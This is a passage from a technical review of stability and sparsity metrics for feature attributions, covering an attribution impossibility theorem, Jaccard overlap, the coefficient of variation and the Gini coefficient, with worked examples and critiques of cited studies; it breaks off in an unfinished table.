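- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

The theorem also assumes what the researchers call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

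The proof considers two credit models. The first scores income above the debt-to-income ratio, and the second does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, which is unfaithful to that model. Putting the debt-to-income ratio first leads to the same contradiction. The researchers also verified the proof with Lean, a proof checker.

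The proof requires only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. It does not use correlation, so the theorem applies equally to uncorrelated features whose scores are close. Correlation matters because it makes opposite rankings likely. The researchers also argue that standard training methods make opposite rankings inevitable for any correlated features, but that argument works only if the features are interchangeable. If an outcome depends on one feature alone, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the first, any reasonable model will rank the first higher, and that ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

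The theorem also does not establish how often the order changes. It counts a ranking as stable only if the order is identical for every possible model, so one exception in a million makes the ranking unstable. Two interchangeable features each come first half the time, and the pair contributes 0 to tau on average. If one feature is clearly more useful, the order may hardly ever change.

The type of model affects how unequal the scores of two correlated features are. In gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to use takes most of the shared signal and leaves less for the other. In a simplified calculation, the first feature's score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the second's, where $\rho$ is their correlation, which gives a factor of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations with trees up to six levels deep, the factor was only 1.3 to 2.0, measured by how often the trees used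 each feature. Lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, can keep one feature and drop the other completely, while a random forest with many trees tends to share the credit equally.

### Averaging over models

One way around the theorem is to use a procedure that always produces the same model. Fixing the random seed does this for a given training set, but the order of two interchangeable features is still arbitrary and may change in the next fold. Another way is to use a training method with a built-in bias toward certain features, which then determines the order.

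The researchers recommend giving up completeness instead. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages their attribution profiles and leaves a pair of features unranked if the gap between the two averages is less than 1.96 standard errors. As before, overlapping training sets can make the standard error too small.

They also provide a formula for the number of models:

$$M = 2.71 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

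where $\Delta$ is the true gap between two features' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. The factor 2.71 is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. If the gap is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth, the formula requires 271.

The researchers also state that 25 models reduce the rate of reversals below 1%, but this holds only for gaps of at least 0.47 standard deviations. For features that are truly interchangeable, the averages are equally likely to fall in either order, however many models are used. Adding models only makes the gap between the averages smaller, so the useful part of the method is the option to declare a tie.

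### Group-level overlap

If correlated features can replace one another, it may be more useful to compare the groups of features selected in each fold than the individual features. Suppose that features C and D in the five-feature example are near-copies. D replaces C in the top three in fold 2, so the mean Jaccard overlap is 0.67. If C and D count as one group, all three folds select the same groups and the overlap is 1. The sum of their scaled scores is also more stable than either score alone. C has 4, 2 and 4 points in the three folds and D has 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 6, 6 and 5.

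Grouping also raises the agreement expected by chance in this example, from 0.46 to about 0.57. If the groups are wide enough, any set of folds will agree, so the groups need to be fixed before anyone looks at the attributions.

Sengupta and colleagues measure both kinds of overlap. Their group Jaccard replaces each selected feature with its group, counts each group once and then computes the ordinary Jaccard overlap. Features belong to the same group if their correlation is at least 0.85 in either direction. The researchers compared four methods by explaining a fixed model first on all the data and then on part of it. MCIR, their own method, scores a feature by the information it adds beyond a few correlated neighbours. PCIR and HSIC measure how strongly a feature is related to the model's output without allowing for its neighbours. These are the overlaps of the top 30 features when the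 smaller sample contained 20% of the data:

| Method | Exact Jaccard overlap | Group Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.674 | 0.609 |
| PCIR | 0.673 | 0.617 |
| SHAP | 0.644 | 0.574 |
| MCIR | 0.585 | 0.641 |

MCIR ranks last by exact overlap but first by group overlap, probably because it often selects different members of the same group between folds. Group overlap can be lower than exact overlap, as it is for the other three methods. Suppose two folds select {A1, A2, B} and {A1, A2, C}, where A1 and A2 are near-copies. The exact overlap is 2/4, but the group overlap is only 1/3 because the two shared features count once. A method that ranks all the copies highly therefore scores lower when they are counted as one group.

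The chance level makes the comparison less impressive. The main text assigns these results to a data set with 561 features, but the appendix describes the data as having 41 features in 35 groups. Two random lists of 30 features would have an average exact overlap of about 0.03 if there were 561 features, but about 0.58 if there were 41, almost the same as MCIR's 0.585. With 41 features, the chance level for group overlap would be roughly 0.6, depending on group sizes, so MCIR's leading score of 0.641 would be only slightly better than chance.

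MCIR's lead also depends on the amount of data. With 60% of the data, HSIC had the highest overlap by both measures. In another comparison in the same paper, SHAP had the highest group overlap, above 0.9, at every correlation threshold tested from 0.60 to 0.95. These results show that the choice between exact and group overlap can reverse a ranking of methods, but they do not establish which method is more stable.

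Groups can also come from how researchers construct the features. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Topological feature-driven TabPFN model for prediction of enlarged hemorrhage and edema*, studied 161 patients who had surgery for meningioma, a type of brain tumour. They described the shape of the swelling around each tumour with 717 features from each type of MRI scan. Many of these features are neighbouring points on the same curve, and the researchers treat each curve as a family. They used Lasso to select features separately in each of five folds.

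The mean Jaccard overlap between the selected families was 0.587 for ADC scans, which measure the movement of water in tissue, and 0.397 and 0.231 for the two other types of scan. Han and colleagues conclude that the features selected from ADC scans varied largely because Lasso swapped features within the same family. This is plausible, since Lasso tends to keep one of several similar features. But they report no overlap for individual features, so readers can't tell how much of the variation these swaps explain.

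On ADC scans, all five folds selected the same three families, out of an average of 4.4 per fold, and these three account for most of the agreement. If two folds with 4.4 families each shared only those three, their overlap would be about 0.52. One of the three appears to consist of a single feature, in which case Lasso had no other feature in that family to select. The study measures which features Lasso selected, not how much the final model relied on them, so a family could appear in every fold and still receive little attribution.

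## Coefficient of variation: spread of attribution size across folds

Kendall's tau and top-k overlap depend only on how the features rank, so a score can double without affecting either of them. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures such changes in size. For feature $j$ over $K$ folds, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

$$\text{CoV}_j = \frac{s_j}{\bar I_j}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(I_{jk}-\bar I_j\right)^2}$$

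Here $I_{jk}$ is the feature's score in fold $k$ and $\bar I_j$ is its mean over the folds. A CoV of 0.2 means that the scores typically differ from their mean by about a fifth. In the five-feature example, with every fold scaled to 20 points, the results are:

| Feature | Scores in the three folds | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 5 | 6.67 | 1.53 | 0.23 |
| B | 5, 6, 8 | 6.33 | 1.53 | 0.24 |
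| C | 4, 2, 4 | 3.33 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| D | 2, 4, 1 | 2.33 | 1.53 | 0.65 |
| E | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

A, B and D vary by the same number of points. D's CoV is almost three times A's only because D's mean is about a third of A's.

The formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $K-1$. Dividing by $K$ instead makes the CoV 18% lower with three folds and 11% lower with five. By default, NumPy divides by $K$ and pandas by $K-1$, so a paper should state which divisor it uses.

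### Averaging over the features

Papers with many features may report only the average CoV. In the example, the unweighted average is 0.38, but features D and E contribute 57% of that average with only 18% of the total attribution. Weighting each CoV by the feature's mean score gives 0.32, which is the sum of the standard deviations divided by the sum of the means (6.31/20).

Minor features often have high CoVs because their scores are small but still noisy. *Risk-Sensitive Machine Learning for Financial Decision Modeling Under Imbalanced Data* explains a model that predicts which bank customers will accept a telephone offer. Across five folds, the standard deviation of the mean absolute SHAP value is between 0.010 and 0.016 for all ten listed features, while its average falls from 0.142 to 0.038. The CoV therefore rises from 0.07 for call length, the top feature, to 0.34 for contact type,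 the lowest-ranked.

The reported CoVs for the lower-ranked features may be too low. Contact type was in the top ten in only three of the five folds, yet the paper gives its range of ranks as 9 to 10, so the range must exclude the other two folds. If the standard deviation also excludes them, the true CoV is probably higher.

An average CoV can hide these differences between features. If a paper's conclusions are about three leading features, the CoVs of those three are more useful than an average over all features.

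### Changes in scale

Suppose a model's profile in fold 2 is twice its profile in fold 1, and its profile in fold 3 is three times its profile in fold 1. Every feature then has scores in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in units of its fold 1 score, so every CoV is 0.5. Tau and top-k Jaccard overlap are both 1 because the features rank in the same order in every fold. Scaling each fold to a common total makes the three profiles identical and reduces every CoV to 0.

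The CoV of raw scores therefore mixes two kinds of change: a change in the overall size of the attributions and a change in how the features share them. In the five-feature example, the choice even affects which feature looks least stable:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoV of scaled scores | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| CoV of raw scores | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

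Feature D has the highest CoV of the five features with scaled scores but the second lowest with raw scores. The totals of the three folds (1.00, 0.50 and 0.80) have a CoV of 0.33. Reporting this figure next to the scaled CoVs separates changes in the total from changes in each feature's share of it.

When one feature dominates, scaling can hide how much its raw score varies. If a feature holds 95% of the total on average, its share can't rise by more than about a twentieth, so its CoV will usually be small. The other features split the rest, and their CoVs can be large.

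### Zeros and negative scores

Santos and Dias (2021) explain in *Note on the coefficient of variation properties* that the CoV of $K$ non-negative scores can't exceed $\sqrt{K}$. (The limit is $\sqrt{K-1}$ if the standard deviation divides by $K$.) A feature reaches the limit when its score is positive in one fold and zero in all the others. With five folds, the maximum is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

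This matters for sparse methods, which may use a feature in some folds and not in others. If a feature has the same positive score in every fold that uses it, its CoV depends only on the number of those folds:

| Folds that use the feature, out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoV | 2.24 | 1.37 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0 |

A feature that scores zero in every fold has no CoV, because the formula divides zero by zero. Dropping such features is reasonable, but the paper should report how many were dropped.

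Santos and Dias also examine Stuart Dodd's 1952 correction, which divides the CoV by its maximum so that the result lies between 0 and 1. They warn against using the corrected value to compare samples of different sizes. For example, a CoV of 0.30 becomes 0.15 with five folds and 0.10 with ten, although the relative spread is the same.

Signed scores cause a more serious problem, because their mean can be close to zero. Suppose a feature's average signed score in five folds is −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the CoV is 9.6. If the last score were −0.1 instead of 0, the mean would be zero and the CoV would be undefined. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Coefficient of variation* defines the CoV only for a positive mean.

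For signed scores, it is better to report the standard deviation and how often the sign changes. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* reports both for the coefficients of linear models over 100 random splits. In a model that predicts the final grades of 649 school students, weekday drinking has a mean coefficient of −0.202 and a standard deviation of 0.097, and its sign flips in 3% of splits. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly consistent.

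### How uncertain the CoV is with five folds

Five scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of the CoV is about

$$\text{CoV}\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5+\text{CoV}^2}{K}}$$

For a CoV of 0.30, this gives 0.10 with five folds and 0.02 with 100 runs. The uncertainty is also asymmetric. The usual 95% interval for a standard deviation from five values runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so an observed CoV of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about 0.18 to 0.86. This range doesn't include error in the mean, which adds further uncertainty.

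Five folds are too few to establish whether an explanation method with a CoV of 0.2 for some feature is more stable than one with a CoV of 0.3. Averaging over many features helps, but less than the number of features suggests, because one unusual fold can affect all of them at once.

The estimate also tends to be slightly too low. For normal data and small CoVs, a common correction multiplies the CoV by $1 + 1/(4K)$, which adds 5% with five folds. A different formula appears in *cv versatile*, a guide to statistical software:

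$$\text{CoV}\times\left(1 - \frac{1}{4(K-1)} + \frac{\text{CoV}^2}{K} + \frac{1}{2(K-1)^2}\right)$$

For five folds and a CoV of 0.30, this adjustment lowers the estimate by about 1%, which is the wrong direction. Either adjustment is tiny compared with the standard error, so reporting the number of folds is more important.

Overlapping training sets make the CoV too low for another reason. If the scores from different folds have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance between folds is on average $1-\rho$ times the variance between models trained on unrelated data sets. A correlation of 0.5 would make the CoV about 29% too low, and adding more folds does not remove this bias.

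The number of samples explained also affects the CoV. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) repeatedly calculated an explanation score called G4, using different numbers of samples. The score's CoV averaged between 0.4 and 0.6 with ten samples and often fell below 0.10 with around 100. According to the paper, the CoV falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but that rule would give 0.13 to 0.19 with 100 samples, so the decline was either steeper or uneven across models. Small test sets in cross-validation can raise the CoV in the same way.

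Averaging over models also reduces the CoV. In simulations in *The Attribution Impossibility*, the CoV of DASH's averaged attributions fell towards 1% with about 25 models. If the models are independent, averaging 25 of them divides the CoV by five, so 1% for the average corresponds to about 5% for a single model. The CoV of an averaged profile is therefore not comparable with the CoV of profiles from single folds.

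### An audit of three educational data sets

With 100 splits, the education audit can estimate CoVs more precisely than a five-fold study can. It trained random forests on three data sets and recorded scikit-learn's built-in importance scores, which measure how much each feature helps the trees separate the training samples. These scores add up to 1 in every model, so the CoVs describe changes in each feature's share. The two averages below follow from the means and CoVs that the audit lists for the ten leading features:

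| Data set | Students | CoV of the top feature | Range for the top ten | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD (online courses) | 32,593 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| UCI Student (secondary schools) | 649 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Higher Ed (university courses) | 145 | 0.21 | 0.18–0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In OULAD, the number of assessments accounts for 51% of the importance and has a CoV of 0.012, while the tenth feature accounts for 0.5% and has a CoV of 0.096. The higher CoVs of the minor features make the plain average CoV more than twice the weighted average. In Higher Ed, however, the student's sex is the second most important feature and has the highest CoV, 0.41, so instability is not always confined to the least important features.

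The audit rates OULAD as the most reliable of the three data sets and Higher Ed as the least, and it finds the CoVs consistent with those ratings. But the CoVs also fall as sample size rises, and more students would normally make the scores steadier whatever the quality of the data. The audit acknowledges that sample size partly confounds its ratings. It also used random splits here, so the low CoVs in OULAD do not show that the importances would be the same for a new course.

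The paper takes the high CoVs in Higher Ed to mean that the feature rankings vary substantially. That doesn't follow from the CoVs alone, because a ranking also depends on the gaps between features. In UCI Student, the features ranked fifth to tenth have mean importances between 0.034 and 0.039, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007. Their order must change often, even though their CoVs are only 0.12 to 0.20.

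### When the size is stable but the order is not

Each CoV describes one feature on its own, so it contains no information about which scores occur together in the same fold. Take two folds and four features:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Tau | Average CoV, raw | Average CoV, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| After exchanging two features' scores between folds | 9, 4, 7, 2 | 5, 8, 3, 6 | −0.33 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

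The exchange affects the second and fourth features. Each still has the same two scores, so no raw CoV changes, but the folds' feature rankings, which matched perfectly before, now differ on most pairs. Scaling reveals the difference here because the original folds differed mainly in their totals.

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, describe the same weakness in a related measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They trained 200 language models to classify French newspaper articles as information or opinion, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and scored the relevance of every word in texts that all of these models classified the same way. The SNR is

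$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{variance between words of their mean scores}}{\text{average over words of the variance between models}}$$

The SNR differs from an inverse CoV because its numerator measures the differences between words, not the size of the scores. In the five-feature example, with folds in place of models, the numerator is 5.72 and the denominator is 1.73, so the SNR is 3.3. Exchanging scores between models changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, and it doesn't change the CoV either.

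Bogaert and his co-authors prefer to correlate each explanation with the mean explanation. The correlation falls after such an exchange, which the SNR does not detect. However, adding the same amount to every word's score in one model changes the SNR but not the correlation. They therefore recommend the correlation for comparing many settings and box plots of the scores for examining a single text. The box plots also show which words vary, which an average over words would hide.

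The mean should exclude the explanation being tested. In the example, correlating each fold with the mean of all three gives an average of 0.89, but correlating it with the mean of the other two gives 0.76. The higher figure is misleading because each fold makes up a third of the mean it is compared with. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this by computing the mean from 90% of the models and testing the remaining 10%.

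Their box plots illustrate instability using the seven highest-scoring words from each explanation of a 51-word text. When training changed only the final layer of the language model, the top sevens from all 100 models contained only ten different words. When training changed all the layers, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found a similar conflict between size and order. They kept the model and the person fixed, ran SHAP five times with different background samples, and compared every pair of runs. They measured size by the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of scores) rather than the CoV. They counted how often two runs differed by more than a threshold derived from randomly generated explanations.

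For the Euclidean distance, this share rounded to 0% for every data set and model. For the Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between the top three features, it reached 24% to 49% on the four main data sets. The highest values came from FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. On the Give Me Some Credit data set, this network's leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons, so the disagreement went beyond swaps around third place.

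The 0% is weak evidence of stability because explanations can easily be closer together than random ones. Hwang and his co-authors say that it does not establish robustness. They suggest that many features had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The CoV has the same limitation. In the earlier example of six nearly tied features, the average CoV is only 0.02 even though tau is −1.

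Hwang and colleagues also found that reducing the variation can make explanations less accurate. They replaced the random background samples with a summary made by K-means, which groups similar samples and keeps one representative of each group. The explanations then varied much less between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of them exceeded the top-three threshold when compared with explanations that used the full background. For a decision tree, 89% exceeded it, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The explanations differed from the full-background ones because the summary defines a somewhat different quantity.

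### The coefficient of quartile variation

One extreme fold can dominate a standard deviation. The coefficient of quartile variation (CQV) is less sensitive to extremes because it uses the quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list:

$$\text{CQV} = \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{Q_3 + Q_1}$$

With five folds and the most common way of computing quartiles, $Q_1$ is the second-lowest score and $Q_3$ the second-highest. For the scores 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20, the CQV is 1/11, or 0.09, while the CoV is 0.84. The CQV would stay at 0.09 if the last score were 200. This is useful if the extreme score is a computing error, but if one model did rely on the feature far more than the others, the CQV misses instability that a comparison of folds should reveal.

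CQV and CoV values are not interchangeable. For normal data, the CQV is about two thirds of the CoV, and for non-negative scores it can't exceed 1.

In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues use the CQV to compare SHAP and LIME on a model of flight delays. They compute it across the flights in each group of similar flights, rather than across folds. A method does well if its attributions for a feature vary about as much as the feature's own values, and SHAP came closer to this than LIME.

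The comparison has a weakness because SHAP and LIME produce signed scores. If a feature's scores are spread evenly around zero, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ nearly cancel in the denominator, and the CQV can become very large even when the scores hardly vary. This may be why Islam and colleagues give its range as zero to infinity.

### Across folds or across features

Researchers can also calculate the CoV across the features of a single profile, which measures concentration, not stability. In fold 1 of the example, the scores 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.74, so the CoV across features is 0.68. It is 0.64 in fold 2 and 0.68 in fold 3.

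If all three folds had the same profile as fold 1, the CoV across folds would be 0 for every feature, while the CoV across features would still be 0.68. A low CoV across folds indicates that a feature's attribution size is stable, but a low CoV across features means only that the features have fairly equal attributions.

Readers should therefore check which scores went into the standard deviation. A CoV across folds gives one number per feature and a CoV across features gives one per profile, but a paper may average either into a single figure for each explanation method. Readers can sometimes tell which was used from the CoV's upper limit. With five folds and non-negative scores, a CoV across folds can't exceed $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, whereas a CoV across 19 features can reach $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.36.

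## Gini coefficient: how unevenly attribution is shared

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures wealth inequality among people. Applied to an attribution profile, it measures how unequally the scores are distributed across features.

The first step is to take the absolute value of every score and sort the results from smallest to largest. With the sorted scores of $N$ features written as $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, define the coefficient as

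$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N-k+\frac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

Many programs use an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_k k\,c_{(k)}}{N\sum_k c_{(k)}} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

In fold 1 of the five-feature example, the sorted scores are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. Multiplying each score by its position and adding the results gives 1 + 4 + 12 + 20 + 40 = 77, so the Gini is 154/100 − 1.2 = 0.34. It is 0.32 in fold 2 and 0.34 in fold 3. Folds 1 and 3 have the same Gini because they contain the same five numbers, but they assign them to different features (A scores highest in fold 1 and B in fold 3). Similar Ginis in every fold are therefore not evidence that the folds agree on which features matter.

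The Lorenz curve shows the same thing as a picture. It starts with the least important feature and plots the running share of the attribution against the running share of the features. For fold 1, the points are:

| Share of features, least important first | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% | 100% |

If all features had equal scores, the curve would be a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 below it. The area below the curve for fold 1 is 0.33. The Gini coefficient is twice the difference between these areas, 2 × (0.5 − 0.33) = 0.34.

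### Averaging evens out a profile

The average of the three scaled profiles has a Gini of 0.29, lower than in any single fold. The formula sorts the scores in ascending order, which maximizes the sum of position times score. In the average profile, E is lowest and A is highest. Fold 1 has the same order, so its sum stays at 77, but using this order lowers fold 2's sum from 76 to 74 and fold 3's from 77 to 73. The average profile's sum is the mean of 77, 74 and 73, which is 74.67 and gives a Gini of 0.29.

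Averaging profiles with equal totals therefore never raises the Gini above the mean of the separate Ginis. The two are equal only if a single ordering of the features sorts the attributions in every fold. If the totals differ, folds with larger totals have more influence on the average, and its Gini can exceed the mean. For example, the profiles (0, 10) and (1, 1) have Ginis of 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, but their average, (0.5, 5.5), has a Gini of 0.42.

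Averaging attributions over samples also lowers the Gini, and the drop can be much larger. Suppose a model bases its prediction for each of five patients on a single feature, a different one each time. Each explanation then has a Gini of 0.8, the highest possible with five features, while the averaged profile has a Gini of 0. Papers should state whether the Gini they report is the mean of the per-sample Ginis or the Gini of the averaged attributions.

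### Six properties

Hurley and Rickard list six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, most of them from the study of income inequality. The table shows the Gini coefficients of their small test vectors. All but one of the comparisons start from (0, 1, 3, 5), which has a Gini of 0.47.

| Property | Change | New vector | Gini | Meaning for attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some score from a larger to a smaller one | (0, 2, 3, 4) | 0.47 → 0.36 | Spreading credit lowers the Gini |
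| Scaling | Multiply every score by 2 | (0, 2, 6, 10) | 0.47 → 0.47 | Profiles with different totals are comparable |
| Rising Tide | Add 0.5 to every score of (1, 3, 5) | (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | 0.30 → 0.25 | A constant background lowers the Gini |
| Cloning | Copy every score | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | 0.47 → 0.47 | Enlarging a map by repeating pixels has no effect |
| Bill Gates | Let one score grow very large | (0, 1, 3, 20) | 0.47 → 0.65 | A dominant feature raises the Gini |
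| Babies | Add zeros | (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | 0.47 → 0.65 | Unused features raise the Gini |

(Two entries in the paper's own table of examples are wrong. The inequality for Rising Tide points the wrong way, and the vector for Cloning, (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5), leaves out the second 3 and the second 5. Its Gini is 0.57, so anyone who checks it would conclude that the Gini fails the test.)

Of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini has all six properties. This is a good argument for using it, but it is weaker than it looks because they also prove that the last two properties follow from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, which leaves only four requirements. Some measures outside their list also meet all of them, including the CoV across features (if the standard deviation divides by $N$) and the Theil index, which is the logarithm of $N$ minus the entropy of the shares. Entropy does badly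 in their comparison partly because they tested it in unusual forms, which give higher values to more even lists.

The cloning property also holds only when every feature is duplicated. Suppose only feature A is duplicated, and the model divides its 8 points equally between the two copies. The profile for fold 1 becomes 5, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and its Gini falls from 0.34 to 0.22, although the model relies on the same information. Strongly correlated features can therefore make a model look less concentrated than it is.

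### Reading a Gini value

The Gini coefficient has a maximum of $1 - 1/N$, reached when one feature has all the attribution. The maximum is 0.80 for five features and 0.95 for 19. Some researchers divide by it so that the scale ends at exactly 1, but the result then changes under cloning.

Unused features have a larger effect. Adding $m$ features with a score of zero multiplies $1 - G$ by $N/(N+m)$. Five such features would raise fold 1's Gini from 0.34 to 0.67. Two studies of the same disease could therefore report very different Ginis just because one measured more irrelevant variables.

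Gini values are easy to misread, as happened with one in the EEG study by Šarčević and Frid, and it helps to convert them into a number of features. If $m$ features have equal scores and the rest have none, the Gini is $1 - m/N$. Turning this around,

$$m = N(1 - G)$$

is the number of equal shares that would produce the same Gini. It is 3.3 for fold 1, which is nearer to an even split among all five features than to dominance by one. It would still be 3.3 after adding the five unused features, since 10 × 0.33 = 3.3.

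As another reference point, if the scores in a large attribution map were random draws from a normal distribution around zero, their absolute values would have a Gini of about 0.41. A map with a Gini of 0.4 is therefore no more concentrated than random scores would be. Averaging the absolute values over many such random maps would bring the Gini close to 0, so this reference value applies to single explanations and not to averaged profiles.

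### Sparsity and concentration

The profiles (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 9) both have a Gini of 0.5. The first is sparse because half of its features have zero attribution. The second has no zeros, but one feature holds 75% of the total. The equal-share number is 2 for both, although the first profile uses two features and the second uses all four.

The two profiles can have the same Gini because their Lorenz curves cross. The lower half of the features holds 0% of the attribution in the first profile and 17% in the second, but the lower three quarters hold 50% and 25%. When curves cross, which profile is more concentrated depends on the measure. If one curve lies below the other throughout, every measure with the Robin Hood and Scaling properties gives the same ranking for profiles of the same length. Plotting the curves is a quick way to see whether the choice of measure matters.

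A paper that makes claims about sparsity should also report the share of features with zero or negligible scores, because readers can't work it out from the Gini coefficient alone.

### Compactness

Shuffling the pixels of an attribution map leaves its Gini coefficient unchanged, because the formula sorts the scores. The coefficient therefore does not measure compactness, which is whether the important pixels lie next to one another.

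This can lead to odd rankings of explanation methods. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods on images and three-dimensional data. Three of the metrics measured complexity, including the Gini coefficient and entropy. All three ranked Grad-CAM, its relatives and the attention-based methods as more complex than the others, even though their maps looked more localised and less noisy to the researchers. The researchers explain that the metrics treat every pixel separately and so favour methods that mark the fewest individual pixels. The three metrics almost always agreed, but because they share this bias, their agreement is weak evidence that the rankings are right.

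The Gini doesn't depend on where the important time points are, so one remedy is to compute it at several resolutions. Suppose 40 of 400 time points have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, so the Gini is 0.9. If the 40 points form one block that lines up with bins of ten, averaging within the bins gives four bins a score of 1 and the other 36 a score of 0, and the Gini is still 0.9. If every bin contains one of the 40 points, all the bins have the same average and the Gini drops to 0. Averaging within bins of equal size can never raise the Gini, because it only moves score from larger values to smaller ones. The size of the drop therefore indicates how scattered the important points are.

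Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. They trained decoders to predict CLIP's representation of an image from a brain scan of a person looking at it. One decoder used standard CLIP and four used adversarially trained variants, which are less sensitive to tiny changes in their input. They used occlusion to find which parts of the image mattered for the match with the prediction.

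At full resolution, the mean Gini was between 0.23 and 0.28 for every decoder and every person, so it hardly distinguished between the models. When the researchers reduced the resolution by keeping only the highest score in each block of pixels, the Gini stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP and changed more for the variants. They conclude that the variants' attributions have more structure that depends on scale.

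Bok and colleagues rely mainly on normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of pixels. This measure is insensitive for large maps. If a tenth of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image share the attribution equally and the rest have none, the Gini is 0.9 but the normalised entropy is still 0.79. In the study, normalised entropy was about 0.99 for every decoder. It also tends to fall as the resolution falls, because the maximum shrinks. A map with half its cells equal and half empty has a normalised entropy of 0.94 at 224 × 224 and 0.83 at 8 × 8, while its Gini is 0.5 at both sizes. The Gini is therefore the better measure for this comparison. However, the study used block averages, which avoid the distortions of taking the highest score, only to check the entropy results.

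### From adversarial training to explanation research

Much of the Gini's use in explanation research goes back to *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Adversarial training changes each training input by up to $\varepsilon$ per input value, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and then trains the model on the altered input. For one-layer models such as logistic regression, and under some assumptions about the features, Chalasani et al. prove that this tends to push a feature's weight towards zero if the feature's link with the outcome is weaker than $\varepsilon$. In such a model, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a weight near zero leads to a score near zero.

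They tested whether the effect also occurs in deeper networks. For each test input, they computed the Gini of the absolute attributions, then averaged the Ginis over the test set and subtracted the average for a normally trained model. As a rival, they used L1 regularisation, the penalty behind Lasso. The results for Integrated Gradients were:

| Data set | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 |
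|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The gain of 0.081 on CIFAR-10 means that the number of equal shares fell by about 8% of the total number of inputs. On the two tabular datasets, L1 regularisation did about as well as adversarial training. This fits the theory, because the models for these datasets have one layer, so sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions.

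Chalasani and colleagues report gains in the Gini coefficient instead of its raw values because some inputs are already sparse. Most of an MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. A high Gini on such data is therefore partly due to the images themselves.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the Ginis themselves. They averaged them over 1,000 test images per data set and compared Integrated Gradients with the plain gradient, taken only at the image itself:

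| Data set | Plain gradient: normal → adversarial training | Integrated Gradients: normal → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
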